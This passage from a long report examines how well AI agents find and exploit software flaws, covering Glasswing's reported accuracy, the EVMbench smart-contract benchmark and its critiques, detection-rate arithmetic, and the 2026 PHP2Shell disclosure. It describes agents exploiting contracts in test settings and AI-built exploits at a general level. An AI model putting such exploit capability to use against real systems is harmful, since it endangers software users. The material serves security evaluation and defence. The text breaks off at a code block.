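The share of a model's reports that are real also depends on how carefully others have already searched the project. Suppose a model raises 10 false alarms on any project of a certain size. In a neglected project with 190 flaws it can find, 190 of its 200 reports are real, or 95%. In a well-tested project with 10 such flaws, only 10 of its 20 reports are real, or 50%. Before the Mythos scan, curl had been through years of fuzzing and several AI scanners, which had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months.

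Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, since its scan was no better than those of earlier tools, though he also wrote that AI tools in general find far more than traditional analysers. Curl's hardening explains only part of the scan's poor result, because the code still had more than one flaw to find. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that curl's next release fixed 18 flaws, a record for the project, including one from 2001. A community effort found them after the scan.

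The rate also depends on which findings are checked. Anthropic's contractors work mainly on the findings that the model rates most serious. Nearly all of the 45 reports to curl were ones the model had rated low, and the scanner's most serious finding had gone to curl separately in September. Of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported by November, it sent 3,225 (63%) directly to maintainers without the outside review that the 94.2% is based on, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them.

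### The dispute over duplicates

VulnCheck, a company that tracks how attackers use known flaws, doubts Anthropic's claimed true-positive rate of 94.2%. It points out that the rate rose from 91.4% between September and November, even though the number of findings Anthropic had marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 and, by November, 419 had been withdrawn. It suspects that the rate doesn't account for what happens to findings after triage.

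That suspicion is largely right, but the findings weren't necessarily false. Anthropic marks a finding as a duplicate when it is the same bug as another of its own findings, and that bug can be real. A withdrawal may mean that Anthropic retracted a mistaken report, that the issue was already known, or that an edit gave the finding a new entry.

The most that the duplicates could change is easy to work out. Suppose that all 1,670 were among the 6,376 findings that the firms reviewed, and that the firms had confirmed every one. Leaving them out entirely gives

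(6,009 – 1,670) / (6,376 – 1,670) = 4,339 / 4,706, or about 92%.

Counting duplicates as failures instead gives 4,339 / 6,376, or about 68%. Duplicates barely affect the chance that a given report describes a real bug. They matter much more for counting separate flaws, and they make the May estimate of nearly 3,900 serious flaws look too high. Anthropic calls the true-positive count only "one proxy for impact" and considers the number of patches more reliable, though patches take a long time to arrive.

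The critics have a stronger case on severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the published findings high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers, counting only findings that both had rated. Some of that gap comes from selecting findings that Claude had rated highly, as in the May sample, and maintainers may rate their own flaws leniently. But contractors paid by Anthropic also lowered many of the ratings, so Claude does seem to overstate severity.

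In June, Garrity objected in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic publishes severity ratings without the measurements behind them, such as how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and what access the attacker needs first. With those measurements, a maintainer who disagreed with a "critical" rating could see which assumption was wrong.

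## How many flaws do agents miss, and what does a clean result mean?

Nobody can count the flaws that agents overlook in live software, because a missed flaw leaves no record. When a search stops turning up new flaws, the reason may be the agent's limits rather than a lack of remaining flaws. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Grok had almost stopped finding new bugs by its third allotment of computation, and someone who had used only Grok could reasonably have concluded that few were left. On the same targets with the same allotments, OpenAI's Sol found 116 bugs, 43 of them with the last allotment.

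Researchers therefore measure detection rates on code with known flaws.

### EVMbench

EVMbench is the best-known test of this kind for smart contracts. OpenAI, the crypto investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released it on 18 February 2026. It contains 120 serious flaws from 40 audits. Most come from Code4rena, a platform where independent auditors compete to find flaws in a project within a fixed time. Others come from the security review of Tempo, a new blockchain for payments.

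Agents attempt three tasks. The table gives the best launch scores, which The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reported:

| Task | What the agent does | How the benchmark grades it | Best launch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Audits a project's code and writes a report | A language model checks whether each listed flaw appears in the report | 45.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
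| Patch | Edits the code to remove the flaws | The project's own tests must still pass, and the known exploits must fail | 41.5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| Exploit | Tries to steal the money on a private blockchain | A program replays the agent's transactions and checks the balances | 72.2% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |

Agents did better at stealing the money than at noticing the flaw, partly because the two scores cover different flaws. The exploit task uses only 24 of the 120. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) also points out that an agent trying to steal money has a clear goal and can keep trying until the money has moved. An auditing agent gets no such signal, and some stopped after finding a single flaw.

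EVMbench concludes that finding flaws was the main bottleneck, and its experiments with hints support this. An older model, GPT-5.2, exploited 62.5% of the flaws without help, 76.4% when told which mechanism was broken and 95.8% with further hints. Hints also raised its patching score from 39% to 94%.

### What the critics found

Two companies that sell security services examined the benchmark within weeks. They have a commercial interest in showing that agents can't replace auditors, but their evidence is specific enough to check.

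The first objection is that the models might have remembered the answers, because about 36 of the 40 projects date from before August 2025 and the audit reports were public. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, ran 26 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort on the original flaws. They then collected 22 thefts from after mid-February 2026, too late for any of the models to have read about them. Peng and Zhou work with BlockSec, one of the two companies.

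Opus 4.6 again came first on the original flaws, with a score of 47.5%. It detected 13 of the 20 new thefts that the researchers could grade, or 65%. If it had earned most of its original score from memory, it should have scored lower on the new thefts. But the new test may be easier, because each case has only one flaw, which a thief had already found. With 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 43% and 82%.

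Other results held up less well. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72.2% of the flaws at launch but at most 49.7% in the new runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools came second on the original flaws and last on the new thefts. Changing only the harness moved a model's detection score by up to five percentage points. Most of these figures come from a single run, so small differences between models mean little.

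None of the five agents that tried to exploit the 22 new cases succeeded on any. Peng and colleagues argue that this directly contradicts the claim that finding flaws is the bottleneck. The result is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where Opus 4.5 exploited most of the recently robbed contracts. SCONE-bench gave agents eight attempts and a tool for finding trading routes, so the failures on the new cases are probably due to the setup as well as the models. Exploit writing has also improved since March. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% for that model on ExploitBench, which tests agents on known flaws in other kinds of software.

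The other company, OpenZeppelin (2026), which publishes a widely used library of contract code, argued that four of the listed flaws are not flaws. One entry describes a subtraction that wraps around to a huge number and lets an attacker drain a deposit, but the contract uses a newer compiler that cancels the transaction instead. Another describes a trader canceling the same order twice and collecting two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the trader's address, which the second one needs.

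All four entries come from the Tempo material, and an agent that correctly ignored them would lose points. OpenZeppelin checked only part of the benchmark. Dropping the four would change the overall detection rate only slightly, from 45.6% to somewhere between 43.7% and 47.2%, depending on how many of them the agent had "found". But several models in the middle of the ranking are only one or two flaws apart, so their order could easily change.

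Paradigm's launch statement, *EVMbench* (Yukseloglu, 2026), mentions an "answer key" showing that each task can be solved. OpenZeppelin replies that one such proof checks an outdated balance in the middle of a transaction that would later fail. On its launch page, OpenAI acknowledges that heavily used contracts get more scrutiny than contest entries, and that the grader cannot judge flaws missing from the list. The page now gives 117 flaws and a top exploit score of 71.0%, without explaining the change. Neither OpenAI nor Paradigm seems to have answered the two critiques in detail.

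### Scores of newer models

Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, reran EVMbench with the models available at the end of May. GPT-5.5 detected 65.8% of the flaws, Opus 4.8 51.7%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 39.2% and GLM-5.1 30.0%. These models came out after EVMbench, so they may have had more chance to learn the answers.

The researchers also gave the agents 83 "skills", folders of auditing instructions that an agent can open when it needs them. GPT-5.5 opened some in every audit and found 18 more flaws than before, which raised its detection rate to 80.8%. Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the latter running in Claude Code, never opened any. Opus 4.8 found two more flaws than before, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro found three fewer. Those small changes are probably chance, which makes GPT-5.5's larger gain look real.

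For ordinary software, the most relevant test for developers is in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It used 265 real code changes that had introduced a flaw into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. An agent received the change and the surrounding code but no hint, and a detection counted only if the agent explained the actual cause. Grok 4.6 detected 78.1%, GPT-6 Sol 76.2%, GLM 5.3 74.7% and Opus 5.5 74.0%. These four scores are too close to rank. The weakest of the eight models, MiniMax M3, detected 32.5%.

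In *Shuttle*, Xue, She and colleagues (2026), three of whom work at CertiK, kept the model fixed and had other AI agents improve the harness for finding flaws in smart contracts over eight rounds. On 13 projects not used in those rounds, the detection rate for flaws of medium severity or higher rose from 28.6% to 70.3%. The rate reached 82.1% on the ten projects used to tune the harness, so a team that tunes its agents on old bugs should expect a lower rate on new code.

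They then entered the system in a live audit contest that ended in November, and it found 34 of the 72 flaws rated medium or high. Here are the best results from each test:

| Test | What the agents searched | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| EVMbench at launch | 120 flaws in contracts | 45.6% |
| EVMbench, models of late May | The same flaws | 65.8%, or 80.8% with skills |
| CyberChainBench, by Huang and colleagues | Contracts that thieves had robbed | 37.5% |
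| Yang and colleagues | 265 changes to ordinary software | 78.1% |
| Xue and colleagues, projects not used for tuning | 114 flaws in 13 contract projects | 70.3% |
| Xue and colleagues, live contest | 72 flaws in one contest | 47.2% |

A detection rate depends on the test as well as the agent. GPT-5.5 produced both the 65.8% and the 37.5%. The rate also depends on the length of the list of flaws. In the live contest, 896 researchers contributed to that list, so it probably included flaws that a small audit team would not have listed.

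### The chance that a flaw remains

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 contracts contain one serious flaw each, and that an agent detects 45.6% of them. It finds 137 and misses 163. The 163 missed contracts look the same to their developers as the 700 sound ones, so the chance that a contract with a clean report has a flaw is

163 / (163 + 700), or about 19%.

The report has lowered the chance from 30% to 19%. If p is the share of contracts with a flaw and d is the detection rate, the general formula is

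p(1 – d) / (p(1 – d) + 1 – p).

The result depends heavily on p, which nobody knows precisely:

| Detection rate | 10% had a flaw | 30% had a flaw | 80% had a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45.6% | 6% | 19% | 69% |
| 65.8% | 4% | 13% | 58% |
| 80.8% | 2% | 8% | 43% |
| 90% | 1% | 4% | 29% |

For a large, complicated contract that nobody has audited, the right-hand column may be the realistic one. In that case, there is a substantial chance that a flaw remains even after a very good agent has checked the contract.

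However, agents rarely report nothing. GPT-5.5 made 274 reports on the 40 EVMbench projects, about seven for each, and only 79 matched a listed flaw. In practice, "clean" usually means that someone has investigated every report and either fixed the problem or dismissed it. If that person wrongly dismisses one real finding in ten, a detection rate of 65.8% falls to 59%. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Opus 5.5 reported nothing on only 6 of the 265 flawed changes, but on another 63 it reported something other than the flaw. A developer who dealt with every report on one of those 63 changes would probably have believed the change was safe.

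Real projects also tend to have more than one flaw. In the runs by Peng and colleagues, Opus 4.6 found 57 of the 120 flaws, but it found at least one flaw in 30 of the 40 projects. A clean result means the agent found nothing in the project, so the relevant detection rate is 75%, which lowers the 19% to about 10%. When flaws come in groups, a clean result is therefore better evidence of safety than the per-flaw detection rate suggests.

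Finding some flaws is a worse sign than finding none, because the agent has often missed others. Suppose a project has three flaws and the agent has an independent 45.6% chance of finding each. It finds at least one 84% of the time but all three only 9% of the time. In 89% of the projects where it finds something, at least one flaw remains after the team fixes everything in the report. A team that has fixed the reported flaws should therefore search again.

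### Which flaws agents miss

These calculations use an average, but agents are much better at finding some flaws than others. In the BlockSec study, all or nearly all of the eight agents found the flaws behind the same six of the 22 new thefts. Those flaws were mostly mistakes inside a single function, such as an unchecked multiplication. Every agent missed the flaws behind another four thefts, which typically involved several contracts or an assumption about an outside service.

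Coinbase's wallet contract had a flaw of the harder kind. The contract let an owner sign one instruction that applied on several blockchains. One such instruction removed an owner by their position in the list of owners, for example "remove owner 2". The list could be in a different order on another blockchain, so the same instruction could remove the wrong person there. Only one of the 26 configurations found this flaw. None of them found either flaw in Sequence, another wallet project, and Opus 4.6 marked one of the flawed parts as secure.

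Xue and colleagues use an invented example to show how an agent can miss a flaw. A vault holds 100 tokens belonging to the owners of 10 shares, so withdrawing one token should cost a tenth of a share. The contract rounds this down to zero, so anyone can withdraw a token for free. An agent might never read the deposit and withdrawal functions together. It might read both and not think of rounding. It might notice the zero case but pass it to the next step as a vague note about "precision loss", or dismiss it because rounding down usually favours the vault. All four mistakes produce the same final report, which omits the flaw. Much of their harness's improvement came from splitting the audit into smaller steps and passing exact conditions between them.

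Yang and colleagues found that in 68% of the misses in ordinary software, the agent had reported a problem in the right file but blamed the wrong mechanism. For example, one change to curl left a pointer to memory that the program had already freed, but four of the eight agents said the program never freed that memory. A careful developer who followed up that report might still have found the real flaw, so the detection rate understates how useful such reports can be. But the agents reached the right file mainly because it was part of the change they had to review, and an agent searching a whole codebase doesn't have that help.

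Agents also found about half of the logic errors, compared with nearly three quarters of the memory errors. They found about 70% of flaws whose cause lay in one file, but under 40% of those whose cause was spread over five or more files.

### Searching again

Xue and colleagues ran their final harness three times on ten projects with 79 flaws. A single run found 61 flaws on average, or 77%, and the three runs together found 64. If the runs had been independent, each with a 77% chance of finding any given flaw, together they should have found about 78.

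If a contract has a 30% chance of containing a flaw, one clean run by an agent that finds 77% of flaws lowers that chance to about 9%. Three independent runs would lower it to 0.5%. At the rates the researchers measured, three runs lower it only to about 7.5%, because the agent found most flaws nearly every time and never found others.

Other studies that ran models repeatedly differ on how consistent the results are from run to run. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), 85% of the known flaws that a model found turned up in all five of its runs. Snyk's own analysis tool had flagged these known flaws, so they may have been easy to find. Only 14% of the models' other reports appeared in every run, and half appeared just once. Rerunning therefore produced many extra reports to check but few additional known flaws. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found much less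 consistency on website plugins, where no model gave the same results in all three runs.

A second and third run are therefore worthwhile, but the benefit of each further run falls quickly. In the Pillow test from *The History Is the Detector*, three runs recovered on average 76% of what ten runs reported, and five recovered 86%. Even ten runs will miss a flaw that the model never recognises.

Adding a different model helps more. The best model that Yang and colleagues tested found 78% of the 265 flaws, while the three best together found about 90%. All eight together found 91%, only one flaw more than the best four, and missed the other 23. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eight missing a given flaw would have been about 1 in 5,400, and together they would probably have found every flaw. Adding an older model from the same family helps least. GPT-5.6 Sol found only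 four flaws that GPT-6 Sol missed, while GPT-6 Sol found 58 that its predecessor missed.

Anthropic's Defending Code harness found six of those 23 flaws, though it finished checking only 22, and raised the detection rate of Opus 5.5 by 7.7 points. It also found all ten flaws that depended on the timing of simultaneous operations, while no agent in an ordinary coding harness found more than six of them. It cost about ten times as much as the ordinary harness, and each of the six successful reports listed more than a dozen findings. OpenAI's Codex Security cost about five times as much as the ordinary harness but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate by 8.3 points, mostly by reporting nothing. Because security harnesses vary this much, a team should test one on the team's own past flaws before relying on a clean result.

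### What human auditors add

The November contest is the best available comparison with people, though some of the 896 entrants may have used agents themselves. Xue and colleagues withhold the contest's name, so outsiders can't check the results. Their system finished third overall. It found 6 of the 8 high-severity flaws, and no entrant found more. One of the six was a flaw that only 13 entrants reported. The team filtered the system's reports and tested proofs of concept before submitting 84 reports, and organisers accepted 78. The other entrants together found 38 medium- and high-severity flaws that the system missed.

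People and agents also find different kinds of bugs. Paina and colleagues compared the bugs that agents reported in ordinary code with those that maintainers later fixed. The agents found more logic errors that made a program subtly wrong. Maintainers found more bugs that appear only in a particular environment (10.8% of theirs, against 4.7% of the agents') and more that someone has to see on a screen to notice. Only about 7% of the agents' findings matched a bug that maintainers later fixed, although the researchers considered 85% valid. Tests that score agents against lists of bugs found by people therefore don't count many of the agents' real discoveries.

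Peng and colleagues recommend using agents to search widely for familiar mistakes and people to supply knowledge of the particular project. The hint experiments make this plausible, since agents improved greatly when told where to look, but those hints came from someone who already knew about the flaw. An auditor without that knowledge can still tell the agent which outside contracts the project relies on and which rules must always hold, but no published test shows how much that raises the detection rate.

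## What does it take to fix a flaw found after release?

A flaw missed in testing may be found years later, when millions of machines run the code. This happened to PHP, a programming language that web servers use to build pages. About 70% of websites use it, including Wikipedia and every WordPress site. On 21 October 2026 its developers released fixes for two critical flaws, which researchers call PHP2Shell. Either could let a stranger run commands on a web server without a password. A PHP developer had noticed signs of the problem in 2024.

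### A weakness that seemed too hard to exploit

PHP normally limits how much memory each web request may use. When a request exceeds the limit, PHP jumps to its cleanup code. If PHP was partway through building a piece of data, the unfinished part still holds leftover bytes. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, the cleanup code then treats those bytes as valid data. An attacker who can choose some of them can influence what PHP does next. The other flaw is similar. After a fatal error, PHP can keep using a record of memory it has already freed, which can affect a later request from somebody else.

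In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab spent two months auditing PHP's source code, but a limited budget confined the work to the most critical parts, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). While fixing the problems Quarkslab found, a PHP contract developer noticed the out-of-memory problem. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* describes what happened next. Nobody knew a concrete way to attack the weakness, so the team put clearer problems first. The proposed fixes all had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs, making servers easier to knock offline or forcing add-on developers to change their code. The security team also required unanimous agreement, and the work stalled repeatedly.

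Giving the problem low priority was defensible at the time. Thai Duong, who runs the security firm Calif, told the Wall Street Journal that people had known about this kind of bug for decades and dismissed it as too hard to exploit (Protos, *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*). That difficulty protected PHP much as unreadable bytecode once protected some smart contracts. Sagi Tzadik of Wiz, a security company owned by Google, told WIRED that nobody had dealt with the bug because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one" (The Vanguard USA, *PHP2Shell*).

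### Who found what, and when

Press accounts disagree on the dates. This timeline combines PHP's account, as @IT gives it, with the chronologies of Calif and Wiz in OKDiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%*:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif starts auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open-source projects |
| 1 August | Calif's Ryan Austin finds several ways to attack PHP |
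| 11 August | Calif reports the out-of-memory flaw; OpenAI independently reports the same cause |
| 14–15 August | Calif sends a working demonstration, and PHP confirms it |
| 19 August | Wiz finds the first flaw independently |
| 21 August | Calif sends its second report |
| 24 August | Wiz reports another way to attack PHP |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports a further one |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes |

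Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* dates the discovery to 11 August, but that was the day Calif reported the flaws. OKDiario mentions four months of quiet work, but the dates it gives span less than three months.

The companies also disagree about how much credit the AI deserves. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, published on the day of the release, says that Calif identified a critical flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol and that Wiz independently found both. Constantin (2026), in *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first*, contrasts this with Calif's write-up. Calif used only generally available models and thought knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. Wiz used Google's Gemini 4 Argon as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that one researcher did in a week what would have taken an excellent team months.

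OpenAI and Wiz's owner both sell the models involved, which is some reason to believe Calif's more modest account. A person noticed the weakness in 2024, and people who knew PHP chose where to look in 2026. The models probably contributed most by turning a suspicion into a working attack. Calif produced one 15 days after starting, for a problem that PHP's developers had set aside for two years because nobody could show it was exploitable.

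Three teams found the same weakness within three weeks. This suggests that keeping such a flaw secret may not prevent attacks, because any attacker with access to similar models could have found it too.

### Ten weeks of repair and a day of leaks

The PHP project made the fix its top priority on 11 August and released it 71 days later. OpenAI attributes the delay to the major changes the engine needed. The fix also had to keep existing programs working, avoid slowing PHP down and remain compatible with third-party add-ons. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Some of them eventually worked on the fix through weekends and around the clock. Since July the project had also published 15 CVEs and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

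The repair met the usual 90-day deadline, but it would have missed the shorter ones that Google and Anthropic have announced. The details would have become public on 10 October under Project Zero's coming 60-day limit, and on 10 September under Anthropic's 30-day limit for critical flaws. A tighter deadline might have pushed PHP's developers to accept an imperfect fix sooner, but it might also have left most of the web exposed with no fix.

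Instead, the plan was to publish everything on 22 October. PHP gave the patches to Linux distributors in advance so that they could prepare packages. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the times of what went wrong, all in UTC:

- **20 October, about 15:00:** The CVE numbers began circulating on forums and social media, along with a wrong release time and an inflated severity score.
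- **19:30:** PHP published a warning and moved the release forward by a day.
- **About 20:00:** Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. It deleted the video, but copies spread.
- **21 October, 07:41:** Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built software, published versions containing the fix more than six hours before the agreed time.
- **14:00:** PHP released the fixes.

Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that a consultant who wrote one early forum post later apologised and explained that a contact had told them there was no embargo. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defends the company in the same article, saying he talked to several researchers first and released the fix to everyone, not only to customers. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could compare the fixed program with the old one while other users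 were still waiting for the update. The React patch had shown that this comparison takes little time with a language model.

A flaw gets harder to keep secret as more organisations need to know about it. If each of 50 organisations has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that none does is 0.99^50, or about 60%. With 100 organisations it is about 37%. Small mistakes also matter more than they used to. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can now build working exploits from public clues, which makes embargoes less effective. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for Red Hat, Fox (2026) maintains that disclosure still needs a process based on human trust, even though AI works quickly. Despite the leaks, the PHP embargo gave distributors time to prepare, and Cloudflare, which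 filters traffic for many websites, had protections running about nine hours before the announcement.

Attackers may have known about the flaw even earlier. Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP*, quotes Amazon's report that someone tried to exploit it on one of the company's decoy servers on 17 October. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaw. The PHP Foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, said there had been no reported exploitation before the fix. Both accounts can be true if nobody attacked a real server before then, or if nobody noticed such an attack.

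### Getting users to install the fix

Many organisations took services offline before the release. Britain shut down 32 government services, the St. Louis Federal Reserve closed its economic data site, and Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its guidance. Cloudflare saw thousands of exploit attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by that evening.

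Few of those attempts seem to have succeeded. In mid-November ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly on Palo Alto firewalls whose control pages were open to the internet. Some experts in the article think people exaggerated the threat, because attacking a live server is harder than giving a demonstration. But Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) mentions dozens of compromised firewalls and a breach of a network affiliated with the US government, which investigators suspect hackers linked to China carried out. Breaches are often confirmed weeks or months later, so the count will probably rise.

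Applying the update was not simple either. Customers of shared hosting had to wait for their provider. After updating, many teams struggled to confirm they were safe, because version numbers were unreliable and external scans produced both false positives and false negatives. PHP's advisory, in its *News Archive* (2026), lists settings that reduce the risk but warns that only an update fixes the flaw completely.

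Old versions made the flaw harder to fix. The PHP project supports only versions 8.2 and later. It made an exception and published minimal fixes for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, but users had to build these from source or get packages from someone else. Protos reports that 27% of PHP sites run version 7 and 7.7% run version 5. Tom's Hardware puts the share of installations on unsupported versions at nearly 73%. Both could be right if about 38% run 8.0 or 8.1, but the figures may count different things.

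A month after the release, more than half of about 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched, according to the internet-scanning company Censys. The flaws were now n-days for their owners, and attackers have become quick at exploiting those. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* describes a campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages printers. An attacker began building exploits four days after the security advisory, breached the first real victim less than four hours later, and went on to compromise at least 440 installations in 48 countries. A security chief explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws* that organisations used to allow seven to ten days to test and roll out a patch.

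PHP's repair continued after October with another security update on 19 November, which Cybernews describes in *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. The update fixed 18 more numbered flaws, several of them critical, and users had to update again. The foundation has since promised to let its security team decide by majority and to involve its leadership earlier in hard cases, according to Root.cz's *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů*. It is also adding staff and audits, and has asked the companies that depend on PHP to provide long-term funding.

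### Thousands of reports, few recorded fixes

PHP's developers concentrated on two flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its strongest models to find and repair flaws, has produced tens of thousands of findings. A public ledger tracks some of them, and VulnCheck has followed the totals:

| | May 2026 | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
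| Published in the ledger | – | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as duplicates | – | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | – | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | – | 202 | 217 |

VulnCheck's detailed comparison, which starts in September, gives the November duplicates as both 1,654 and 1,670, but only the lower number adds up. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists the other published findings as 4,866 that Anthropic has reported to maintainers, 193 that it has yet to report and 217 that have been fixed.

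Measured against all findings, 217 fixes is about 0.6%. That comparison is unfair, because maintainers have never seen most of the findings and so could not have fixed them. Measured against the findings that Anthropic has reported, the share is

217 / (4,866 + 217), or about 4.3%.

Even this figure is probably too low, because Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches and maintainers can fix flaws without telling Anthropic. VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, and most of those probably came with a fix. On 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard counted 629 patches out of 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. The ledger records only 15 new fixes in eight weeks across hundreds of projects, but curl alone fixed 18 flaws in a single release, so the low count probably reflects slow record-keeping more than slow repair.

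VulnCheck calls the result "a staggering failure" because the 442 CVEs are only about 0.5% of the year's total and attackers are known to have used just two of them. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, including which ones attackers exploit, so it has a commercial interest in judging the work by exploited flaws. That is also a poor measure of work that aims to fix flaws before attackers learn of them. VulnCheck reads the jump in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. A clean-up of Anthropic's records is a more likely explanation, because Anthropic uses that label for repeats among its own findings.

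In October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The shortage of reviewers explains why it had reported so few findings by November, but not why maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the reported ones. Some reports were recent, but maintainers also have limited time, and more reviewers at Anthropic would only send them reports faster.

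### Attempts to relieve maintainers

OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet in June to reduce the work that reaches maintainers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) promises that security engineers will review findings and help repair the flaws. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that in the first week, engineers working with GPT-5.5-Cyber found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects. They proposed 64 code changes, 37 of which maintainers had accepted, and filed 51 public issues, 19 of which were already fixed. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours.

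These numbers measure something different from Glasswing's, which look far worse. The accepted changes include new tests and features as well as security fixes, and the projects had volunteered. The first week's results also came from dozens of engineers whose schedules Trail of Bits had cleared, and providing that much staff time for every open-source project would be expensive. Trail of Bits concludes that finding bugs is now the easy part, and that the hard part is confirming them, rating their severity, writing patches that maintainers will accept and coordinating disclosure.

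Its advice to overloaded maintainers starts with duplicates, which even simple AI tools can detect by comparing new reports with open ones. False alarms and inflated severity ratings are harder to handle. The engineers got the best results when a project had written down its threat model and severity criteria and told agents to read them. These documents also help with reports from strangers, whose agents can read them before sending anything.

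Anthropic launched its OSS Scanner on 8 October, taking the idea from Google's OSS-Fuzz. Maintainers request a scan and triage the results themselves, which avoids the bottleneck at Anthropic. VulnCheck objects that this shifts the work onto the people Glasswing was meant to help. Taking part is voluntary, though, and curl's 45 reports support both sides. Most described only ordinary bugs, but curl wanted to fix them.

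The surge in reports has affected reward programmes most. Google stopped taking submissions to its reward programme for open-source software on 1 October and will reconsider in early 2027. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* attributes the pause to a sharp rise in invalid reports, many apparently written by AI. Curl had ended its bounty earlier in the year. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that its security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because different people kept finding the same bugs with the same tools.

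The economics of a bounty explain much of this. If a report costs c to produce, has a chance p of being accepted and earns a bounty B, sending it pays whenever

p × B > c, or p > c / B.

Suppose the bounty is $500. A report that takes $200 worth of work is worth sending only if it has more than a 40% chance of earning the bounty. If an agent can draft the report for $2, that threshold falls to 0.4%. The maintainer could then receive up to 250 reports for each valid one, and nobody pays the maintainer to read them. Ending the bounty removes that incentive, but it also removes the reward for people who find serious flaws. Ending curl's bounty may have helped stop the invented reports the project used to receive, but AI models were also improving over the same period.

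### What an earlier find avoids

Nearly every PHP version since 5.4 has at least one of the two flaws. If a developer had caught them before 5.4 was released, PHP would still have needed a sound way to handle running out of memory, which might still have been hard to design. But no add-ons would yet have depended on the faulty behaviour, and the team could have delayed the release while it debated the fix. The team would have needed no CVE number, embargo or advance copies for distributors, and a mistaken forum post would have harmed nobody. Above all, users would not have had to update, because none of them would have been running the faulty version.

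Finding a flaw earlier helps only if someone acts on it. PHP's developers were warned of a weakness in 2024 but set the warning aside because they knew of no way to exploit the weakness. A team that dismisses an agent's report before release for the same reason may have to make the same repair later, in public. Agents have made exploits much cheaper to write, so the difficulty of exploiting a known memory error is now a weak reason to leave it in place.

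Testing one's own code doesn't remove flaws in components that other people wrote. When attackers broke into firewalls through a flaw in PHP, the firewalls' makers had to wait for PHP's fix and then pass it on to their customers.

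## How can a smart-contract team audit its code with agents before deployment?

A smart-contract team can search its own code before deployment much as a thief would search it afterwards, while a repair still costs only a developer's time. A sensible procedure has seven steps:

1. Write down the rules that the contract must never break.
2. Deploy the contract on a forked chain, with realistic balances and the other contracts it will rely on.
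3. Ask agents to list its flaws, and separately ask them to take its money.
4. Replay every theft that an agent claims.
5. Repair each real flaw and add a test that fails without the repair.
6. Run the agents again on the repaired code.
7. Send the result to human auditors.

The evidence for these steps comes from separate studies, and a small invented token shows how they fit together.

### From a rule to a failing test

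Suppose a token pays its holders part of every trade, in proportion to what they hold. The developers add a calculator so that a holder can estimate the payment from a possible trade. This is the relevant part of the contract, in Solidity:

```solidity
contract RewardToken {
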